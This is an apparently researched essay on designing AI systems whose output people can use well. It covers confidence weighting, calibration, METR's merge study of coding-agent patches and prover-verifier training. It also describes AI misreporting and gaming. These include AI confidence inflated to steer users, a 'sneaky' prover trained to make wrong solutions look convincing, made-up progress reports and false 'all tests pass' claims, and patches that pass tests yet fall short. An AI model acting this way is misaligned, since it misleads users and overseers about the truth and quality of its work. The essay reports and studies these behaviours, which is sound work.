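The acceptance rule compares the AI's confidence with a fixed human accuracy, but people are better at some cases than others and tend to take advice when they feel unsure. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) account for this by weighting each training example by 1 − C, where C is a person's confidence on that example, between 0 and 1. The AI therefore learns most from the cases where people are likely to want help.

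They tested this on photographs of five easy objects, such as churches and golf balls, and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, 206 people labelled images without help, and the researchers used how much people agreed on each image to estimate confidence. They then trained two copies of the same neural network on the same images, one with the weights and one without. In the main experiment, 130 people each classified 18 images with help from one of the two networks. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and those for people alone come from the pilot, which used different images.

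| Images | People alone | Standard AI | Weighted AI | Team with standard AI | Team with weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86 | 86 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
| Dogs | 46 | 61 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| All | 66 | 73 | 67 | 68 | 75 |

In a test with real people, the weighted AI was 6 points less accurate than the standard one, but its users were 7 points more accurate than the standard AI's users. The weighted AI performed poorly on objects, but this did its users no harm because they could recognise a golf ball without help. Users of the standard AI would have done better by copying all of its answers.

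The cause is also fairly clear, since the networks differed mainly in how their training weighted the images. However, Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both networks early, at about 65% accuracy. A fully trained network would have been so accurate on these images that people could have added little. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an AI that has to be weak somewhere, but it provides little evidence about one that could be excellent at both objects and dogs.

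*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a similar result from a simulated hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions with help from one of several algorithms, which could recommend hiring, recommend not hiring or give no recommendation. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own information than with ones optimised as if the algorithm made the decision itself. They did best with the algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. With its help, they outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. This is unusual, as a 2024 meta-analysis found that human–AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

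A designer may have records of people's unassisted decisions but no data on how they respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people are more likely to follow advice on cases they handle badly, the algorithm should learn from their mistakes. In hiring, for example, an algorithm that learned only which applicants turned out well would learn much that the manager already knows.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

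A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The acceptance rule depends on calibration, but calibration alone isn't enough. A classifier that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

The user needs the classifier to report higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the confidence,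 but improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training.

In one experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. Each person worked with one of five AI assistants.

| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
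|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant with 55% accuracy was about as good as its users, yet it helped them significantly more than three assistants that were 11 points more accurate. In the last two rows, the extra 11 points made no visible difference, a case of absent transfer. They should have made some difference, because people who accepted every answer the AI was confident about and otherwise relied on themselves would have been right about 84% of the time with the more accurate assistant and 81% with the other. Both groups scored below these figures, and the group with the more accurate assistant had the larger shortfall. With only 21 to 23 people per assistant, some of that gap could be chance.

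The researchers set the accuracy and sensitivity of these assistants directly, but the two seldom vary so independently in real models. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on a reading test, accuracy and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate model usually had the more informative confidence too. Their theory also rules out a reversal when the user is only guessing, because someone with no knowledge of their own should accept every answer, which leaves accuracy as the only thing that matters.

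### Overstating the AI's confidence

People don't always take a confidence figure at face value. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether showing the wrong figure could improve decisions. They used four tasks with two possible answers each: identifying a painting's period or a photograph's city, detecting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then move their answer.

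The "AI" advice was really the average response of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. People changed their response about half the time after seeing it. From this data, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small neural networks to imitate users. One predicts whether a person will react to the advice, and the other how much they will change their response.

They then looked for an adjustment to the AI's displayed confidence that would give this human model the best final answers. The adjustment multiplies the log-odds of the advice (the logarithm of the odds that it is right) by one number and adds another. It never changes which answer the AI recommends. If the added number is 1, for example, the displayed confidence is never below 73%. The fitted adjustment raised the displayed confidence well above the AI's real accuracy.

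The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly assigned them to see the original or the inflated confidence. Inflating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all of the tasks, with larger gains where the advice was better. They repeated the test in the United Kingdom with 50 people for each of two tasks. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

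*Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford HAI, part of the researchers' university, describes this as worse AI helping people more. The AI's calibration was worse, but its recommendations were identical.

The gain depends on people having underused good advice. In the paintings task, participants were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing the original advice, but the advice was right 90% of the time. Almost anything that pushed them towards it would have helped. Inflated confidence harms people who already use confidence sensibly. Suppose Model B in the invented example showed 80% confidence on its harder cases instead of the true 60%. The person would accept those answers and earn 0.20 points on each instead of 0.50, and the team's average would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

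Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They intended it to show that developers need to model the user. Participants never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn that the AI's stated confidence was too high. People who use a tool every day might notice this and start to discount all its output, including warnings that deserve attention. The study didn't test experts, who are more likely to know better than the AI.

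Confidence can be adapted to the user in a more honest way. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) starts from the problem that an AI's confidence can be calibrated overall but still mislead people when they combine it with their own. The study's 703 participants played a game in which they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess.

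The AI was perfectly calibrated, but one version of the game showed players a misleading selection of cards. When the pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, the player tended to see fewer red cards, and vice versa. A player's own impression therefore suggested correcting the AI's estimate in the wrong direction. Players whose first guess was wrong ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often in versions without this conflict. Their earlier paper, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), found conflicts of this kind in the painting, sarcasm and census tasks.

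To reduce the conflict, the researchers used games from 302 other players to adjust the AI's estimates, making them more accurate at each level of the player's own confidence. This raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong for players whose first guess was already the better one and weak for the rest. The gain is smaller than in the British test of inflated confidence, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. Unlike inflating the AI's confidence, this adjustment doesn't rely on telling users something false.

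### When checking isn't worth the effort

The acceptance rule also explains why people might follow an AI they know is less accurate than they are. If a person is right 80% of the time and the threshold is 75%, they benefit from accepting an answer with 77% confidence. Accepting it may not be in the interest of a patient or an employer, who is harmed by a mistake but doesn't have to make the effort to avoid it.

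Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried to correct this by offering people bonuses for solving tasks themselves. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and could either accept the AI's answer or solve each image themselves. One group earned a fixed amount for every right answer. A second earned less per answer but got a bonus for each image they chose to solve themselves and got right. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

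| Payment | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy where people beat the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted advice, but their effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences in accuracy as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, which would normally be well within chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. People offered it gave about 15.4 right answers each (accuracy multiplied by the number of images completed), compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus.

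Some participants claimed the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. This was most common when every image carried a bonus. The payment scheme counted those answers as independent work, although the participants had relied on the AI and spent extra time doing so.

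## Mathematical solutions and work reports that are correct but hard to follow

A classifier's user sees an answer and a confidence figure. A language model can also show its working, which the user can check if they can follow it in the time they have. In the simple model, the time this takes is part of c(y), but a score for correct answers leaves it out.

### Rewarding the answer alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to worked solutions when training rewards only the final answer. They used a model from the now-old GPT-4 family that had already been lightly trained on human-written mathematics. The model wrote out solutions to grade-school word problems, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when a program found that its final answer matched the known one.

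The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from the starting model, from two later points in training, and from a second training method described below. The judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. About half of the solutions were wrong. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four judges who did no better than chance.

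People could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They took longer to judge the trained model's solutions, and according to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors.

The same model wrote both sets of solutions, before and after training, so the training very likely caused the drop. It is harder to say how much of the drop came from confusing writing and how much from length, because people had the same 45 seconds to read longer solutions. A more accurate model also makes its remaining mistakes on harder problems, which may be harder to judge. The drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

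### Training with a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to give the model a reader during training. The reader, or "verifier", was a much smaller model, typically built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The larger model, which writes the solutions, is the "prover". Training goes through several rounds, each with two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
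2. The prover learns to write for that verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions with high verifier scores. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions with high verifier scores.

Both models start each round from their original state, and only the verifier's training examples change. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round appears among its examples in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a subtler one. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. A later one, about roommates painting an apartment, divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons of paint when three would be enough.

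The exact reward matters. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average for the batch. In the helpful role, the reward is:

- V′ if the solution scores above average and is correct
- −V′ if it scores above average and is incorrect
- −1 if it doesn't score above average.

The sneaky role swaps the first two. Under this rule, a correct solution that the verifier rates below the prover's other attempts earns −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. The researchers also tried a rule that always put correctness first, but it worked less well. The two provers quickly settled into different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

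By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. The helpful prover also solved far more problems than the starting model, but OpenAI reports that it gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained on answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on answers alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

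The method's results depended on how weak the verifier was relative to the prover. They were similar for verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive padding. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

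### Whether the judges' errors would hurt a user

A user who misjudges solutions twice as often isn't necessarily worse off, because the more accurate model gives them fewer wrong solutions to catch. Suppose a user misjudges 15% of the checkable model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, with each rate the same for right and wrong solutions. These error rates are invented, but the accuracies are the 60% and 80% given above.

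| | Checkable model | Model trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| User's errors in judging them | 15% | 30% |
| Correct and accepted | 51% | 56% |
| Wrong and accepted | 6% | 6% |

Here the user accepts the same number of wrong solutions from both models and more right ones from the model that is harder to follow. If the user's error rate with that model were 40%, they would accept wrong solutions 8% of the time and right ones only 48% of the time, so the easier model to check would be better on both counts. The experiment shows that optimising for answers made solutions harder to check, but not which model would have served people better.

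### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, so making the text readable may have interfered with finding the answer. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn its solutions into readable proofs.

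Kim and Lee built such a pair with small, older models. They first trained a solver on correct answers alone, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers, as in the original game. The faithful version was penalised for writing convincing text when the solver's answer was wrong, so it had no incentive to make mistakes look good.

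| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The single model's low score probably exaggerates the benefit, because that model lost far more accuracy than the original prover had. Kim and Lee note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They saw the translator's output become shorter and better structured, but did not test it with human readers.

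A translated solution also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable for a mathematical argument, which a reader can check without knowing how it was found, but it would be a serious fault in a report on work done, where the reader needs to know what happened.

### Reasoning that weaker models can use

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* compares 12 open models that write out their reasoning by how much that reasoning helps a weaker model. The researchers took about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems, cut each off at different points and had two small models continue from there. Reasoning scored higher the more often the small models reached the right answer.

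More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning. The correlation was −0.39 and barely changed after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate, so an accurate model can still write helpful reasoning. The correlation is weak evidence that training for accuracy caused the difference, because there were only 12 models and they differed in many ways besides accuracy.

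Short reasoning wasn't reliably more helpful. Gemma-3-12B used an average of 686 tokens (words or parts of words) and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 and came second. A person might rank those two the other way round, because reading eight times as much text is much harder for a person than for a small model.

Developers have also noticed changes in models' reasoning text. Anthropic describes the reasoning of its model Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on answers makes reasoning harder to read by default.

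### Reports from coding agents

Users need to read a model's reports, though they rarely need to read its reasoning. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, sometimes for hours, and then reports what it did to the user. In 2026, many users complained that they couldn't understand these reports, which is a separate problem from the quality of the code.

A post on slhck.info (2026), a personal blog, gives an example from Claude, Anthropic's model: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". This probably means the program should limit how long it waits for a study that has stopped responding, so that a direct link to a page still works. Each word has a meaning in software, but the reader has to know which "study" and which "deep-link" the agent was working on, and "study-lifecycle handlers" looks like a label the agent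 made up.

The blogger noticed this style more often when Claude had been working alone for a long time, perhaps because it coined terms as it worked and then used them in its report. But Claude wrote an equally dense message, about a "fleet-storm collapse", after a single turn, so long sessions can't be the only cause.

When the blogger asked for a corrected version of a report, Claude made a different mistake and wrote for someone who had studied the previous version. It used headings saying that a cause had been "misstated", although a new reader would never have seen the original statement. It also labelled some findings "Retracted" and opened one report with a table of changes. slhck.info suggests that the habit comes from training on code edits, where describing only the changes works well, but this is a guess.

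In *Pairing with AI #2* (2026), a programmer describes similar trouble with Claude Opus 5. While reviewing code that suggests text descriptions for images, the model compared the suggestions to a meal and an acknowledgement message to its garnish, then warned that "garnish shouldn't be able to take the meal down". This apparently meant that a failure to send the acknowledgement shouldn't stop the suggestions from appearing, but the programmer had to work that out from the metaphor.

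Anthropic says in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide for developers, that after long sessions the model can write text that is hard to follow. Its examples are chains of arrows in place of sentences, overly technical phrasing, and references to thinking that the user never saw.

These accounts show that some users struggle with some reports. They don't show how common the problem is, and people are more likely to post about a confusing message than a clear one. They also don't measure the effects of the confusion, such as the time people spend asking for explanations or the mistakes they make when they don't ask.

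### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that the graders used in training have more information than a newcomer reading the output. The grader is often another language model, and it may read the full record of the agent's session, including every file and command. If the agent's final message leaves out something a newcomer would need, the grader already has that information from the record, so the omission may not lower the score. Training then does little to teach the agent to restate it.

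No one seems to have published a test of this idea, but a developer could run one by training two copies of an agent that differ only in whether the grader sees the whole session or just the final message. People who hadn't followed the work would then read both agents' reports. If the idea is right, they should better understand the reports from the agent whose grader saw only the final message.

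Agents may also learn to write for other models. They send instructions to helper agents and leave notes to use later in their own work, after the software has condensed the earlier conversation. Language that suits those readers could carry over into messages for people.

The school-mathematics experiment partly tests this, with mixed results. Solutions stayed readable for people when the model was trained to write for a much smaller model, but not when it was trained to write for an equally large one, although the human evidence on the larger reader comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So training to write for another model isn't harmful in itself, and the reader's ability seems to matter. A small model may still be a poor stand-in for an agent's user, who may have the expertise it lacks but not have seen the last three hours of work.

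A third explanation is that developers optimise what they can measure, and readability is hard to measure. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by someone who trains language models, makes this argument about prose in general. It adds that no company is willing to give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better writing. Reward models might not help, because in the comparison of 12 reasoning models, open reward models' ratings did not track how useful the reasoning was to weaker models.

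This explanation has the best experimental support. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for its answers, readability fell. It recovered when they added a rough measure of readability to the reward. The length-penalty experiment by Clark and colleagues fits this pattern. Neither experiment involved a coding agent, so they show that the mechanism exists but not that it produced the agents' jargon.

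Some of the terseness may be deliberate. In *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (The Closing Window, 2026), a user who found the model harder to follow on complex work traces the change to Anthropic's release notes, which describe a more direct tone and answers whose length depends on the task's complexity.

Normally, only a model's developer can trace a stylistic habit to a particular reward. OpenAI did this in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), after its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words.

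The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to responses with that personality. OpenAI believes that reusing model-written answers as training examples helped it spread. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent.

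The goblin case shows that a reward can teach a habit nobody intended, and that the habit can appear far from where the reward applied. It isn't direct evidence about illegible reports, because a goblin in an answer doesn't stop anyone from understanding it. A developer could check for invented labels or missing context in the same way, by testing whether any reward favours outputs with these problems.

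### Asking for plain English

Anthropic says that telling agents to write clearly helps, which suggests that they haven't lost the ability to do so. Its guide includes an instruction for developers to copy. The instruction allows shorthand while the agent is working, but asks for a final message that someone who saw none of the work could follow. It tells the model to start with the outcome, write complete sentences, explain each file or setting it mentions, drop any labels it made up, and "choose clear" over short when the two conflict. Anthropic gives no figures for how well this works.

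The programmer troubled by Opus 5 took a stricter approach, based on Simplified Technical English. The European aerospace industry developed this restricted form of English in the 1980s for aircraft maintenance manuals, so that non-native speakers could follow them safely. The full standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The programmer turned some of its principles into a standing instruction and found Opus 5 understandable again within a few days.

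A later addition to that instruction requires the main clause to come first. Claude had written, "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds", which puts one fact inside another. The revised version states that the behaviour still holds, then states in a separate sentence that only the comment is gone.

The blogger at slhck.info had less success, and reports that Claude doesn't always comply with a request for plain English. These accounts are all impressions from single users or from the company that sells the model. A proper blind test would measure how quickly and accurately people can act on reports written with and without the instruction.

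Still, the reports of success suggest that much of the problem comes from default habits, which are easier to change than abilities. An instruction is less likely to fix errors about what the reader knows, because unless someone tells the agent, it usually can't tell whether the user watched every step or has just come back from a break.

Models also differ in how easy their output is to follow, and newer versions are not consistently better or worse. The programmer had no such trouble with Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet models, yet Anthropic's own warning is about Fable 5. The next version has a different weakness, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. It sends fewer updates during long tasks and may end with a message that covers only the last step. Clark and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 suggests that a newer model can also be easier to read.

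Readers also change as they get used to the style, which regular users have nicknamed "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a program to translate it, points out that many of its expressions, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", come from existing technical fields. Claude uses them more often and packs them more tightly than people do. Someone who learns the style can understand a report at once instead of asking for a simpler version. Deng has caught himself using phrases such as "byte-identical".

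For such a user, c(y) falls with practice, and a dense report may be better than a long one. People adapted in a similar way to the self-play agent in the cooking game. But the learning takes effort, and it doesn't help a colleague who receives the same report and hasn't spent months with the agent.

### Clear and false

Readability can be added to a score that lacks it, but scoring clarity alone can reward a pleasing falsehood as readily as a clear truth. The report "All the tests pass" is short, plain and welcome even when some tests fail. The risk is greatest when the truth is unwelcome, because readers may then accept a false report more easily than an honest one.

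Kirchner and colleagues tried something close to this by rewarding a prover only for its verifier score, whether or not its answers were correct. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right, by which point it had learned to score well with wrong solutions. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally made it harder to fool, but the researchers found no sign that people judged the resulting solutions more accurately. The human comparison came from the flawed pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

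The same pilot found that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. Text that is hard for a small model to fault may therefore be hard for people to fault too, whether it is right or wrong. The full method avoids rewarding the helpful prover for wrong solutions by using the known correct answer to each training problem, but reports on software work rarely come with such an answer.

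Developers can still check many of a report's claims against the record of the session. Anthropic recommends a separate instruction that tells Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against its tool results and to admit what it hasn't verified. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It concerns whether a report is true, so developers would need to test it separately from the request for plain English.

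### Proofs that a computer has checked

False claims are much less of a problem when the scoring is done by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. Nobody has to read one to know that its conclusion holds, but someone must confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

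A mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true, so that they can build on it, can rely on the checker without reading the proof. But the checker's score doesn't measure how hard the argument is to follow, which matters to anyone who wants to understand why the theorem is true or use the method on another problem.

Some mathematicians say understanding matters most to them. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Harris also co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, endorsed it too, saying in a statement quoted by The Next Web that he generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

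Harris describes a goal and Scholze a preference. Neither reports having tried to read a machine-checked proof and found it hard to follow. As in the 45-second test for school problems, researchers could give mathematicians a fixed time with a proof, then ask them to explain its main idea or adapt it to a related problem.

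## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Software tests confirm less than a proof checker does, because they only check whether a program gives the expected results on chosen cases. Developers can still use them as a score that is easy to compute and as a training reward for coding agents. But a project's maintainers also have to read new code, fit it in with the rest and change it later. They review each proposed change, called a patch, and decide whether to merge it into the project.

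### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each task comes from a problem that a user reported and a developer later fixed. The agent receives the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, then edits the code. A program grades the result with two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

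- Tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, which show whether the patch solves the problem.
- Tests that passed both before and after the fix, which show whether the patch breaks something else.

The patch has to pass all of the tests. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when given (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that it now returns that expression. The test does not check whether the repair is tidy or whether it would confuse the next person to work on the function.

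OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks by having 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. It discarded 68% of them, mostly because at least one of three reviewers thought that the description was too vague or that the tests might reject good solutions.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that about 90% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. For the 39% that would take under 15 minutes, the original fix changed five lines on average. Nearly half of all the tasks come from the web framework Django.

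In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks. By September 2026, the best system solved 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026).

### METR's merge study

In a study published in March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches written by agents. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of them had passed the tests.

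The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They often saw several patches for the same issue, but this didn't make them noticeably stricter or more lenient over time.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so even a good patch had a fair chance of rejection. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time gets a normalised score of 50%, because 34% is half the human rate. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

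Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before normalisation and 24.2 points below them after it (standard error 2.7). These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR summarises this by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

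The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the normalised gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap appeared in all three projects but was much larger in pytest (43 points) than in Sphinx (23) or scikit-learn (18).

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

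| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. However, METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The large difference between the last two columns is much better established than the ranking of models within either.

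### Why maintainers rejected patches

For each patch they rejected, the maintainers could choose one of three main reasons. From least to most serious, these were poor code quality (such as needless length or a style that didn't match the project's), breaking other code, and not properly solving the reported problem.

All three reasons for rejection contributed to the gap, so part of it comes from faulty code that the tests missed and better tests could catch. Only the rejections for quality involve code that works but that people don't want to maintain.

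The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Its patches were still better, since many that would have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models, despite a similar test score.

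*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a quality failure by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to write a helper function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, and then to use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the others directly to standard error.

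Users see the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. In the simple model, that developer's edit is the next step h. The patch gets full marks on a test of the program's current output because the test does not cover that edit.

### A weak sign that the gap is growing

In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than normalised merge rates (standard error 5.5). The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it is based on only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), so it could easily be zero. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

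METR's data don't support the stronger conclusion of an online post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to show this, especially when they come from different makers and vary in size. METR's own breakdown also shows better code quality in the newest of them.

### One attempt, without feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after reading the maintainers' comments. The developers of the 47 human patches could do this before their work was merged. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, including failures to follow a project's standards.

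The reviews also differed from normal ones in ways that could favour either the agents' patches or the human ones. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents because they had not been told to write any. The human patches had an advantage too, because a maintainer might recognise a change that was already in the project. The usual automatic checks on style and tests weren't available for any of the patches.

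A rejection doesn't show how much work remains. A rejected patch that needs two minutes of tidying could still save a maintainer an hour. METR partly addressed this by also counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI models' success rates were still only about half their rates on the automated tests. Many of the rejected AI patches therefore seem to have needed more than minor tidying. METR suggests that a future study should measure how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.

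### Results with 2026 models

The newest model in the merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, but no one seems to have repeated the study with them. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, the benchmark that the LOG_WARNING example comes from. Its maker, Cognition, also makes the coding agent Devin.

More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which means the maintainers would refuse to merge a patch that fails one, and such a patch scores zero. Any other patch's score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance. The grading is automated. Tests check behaviour, other checks detect changes to unrelated files, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

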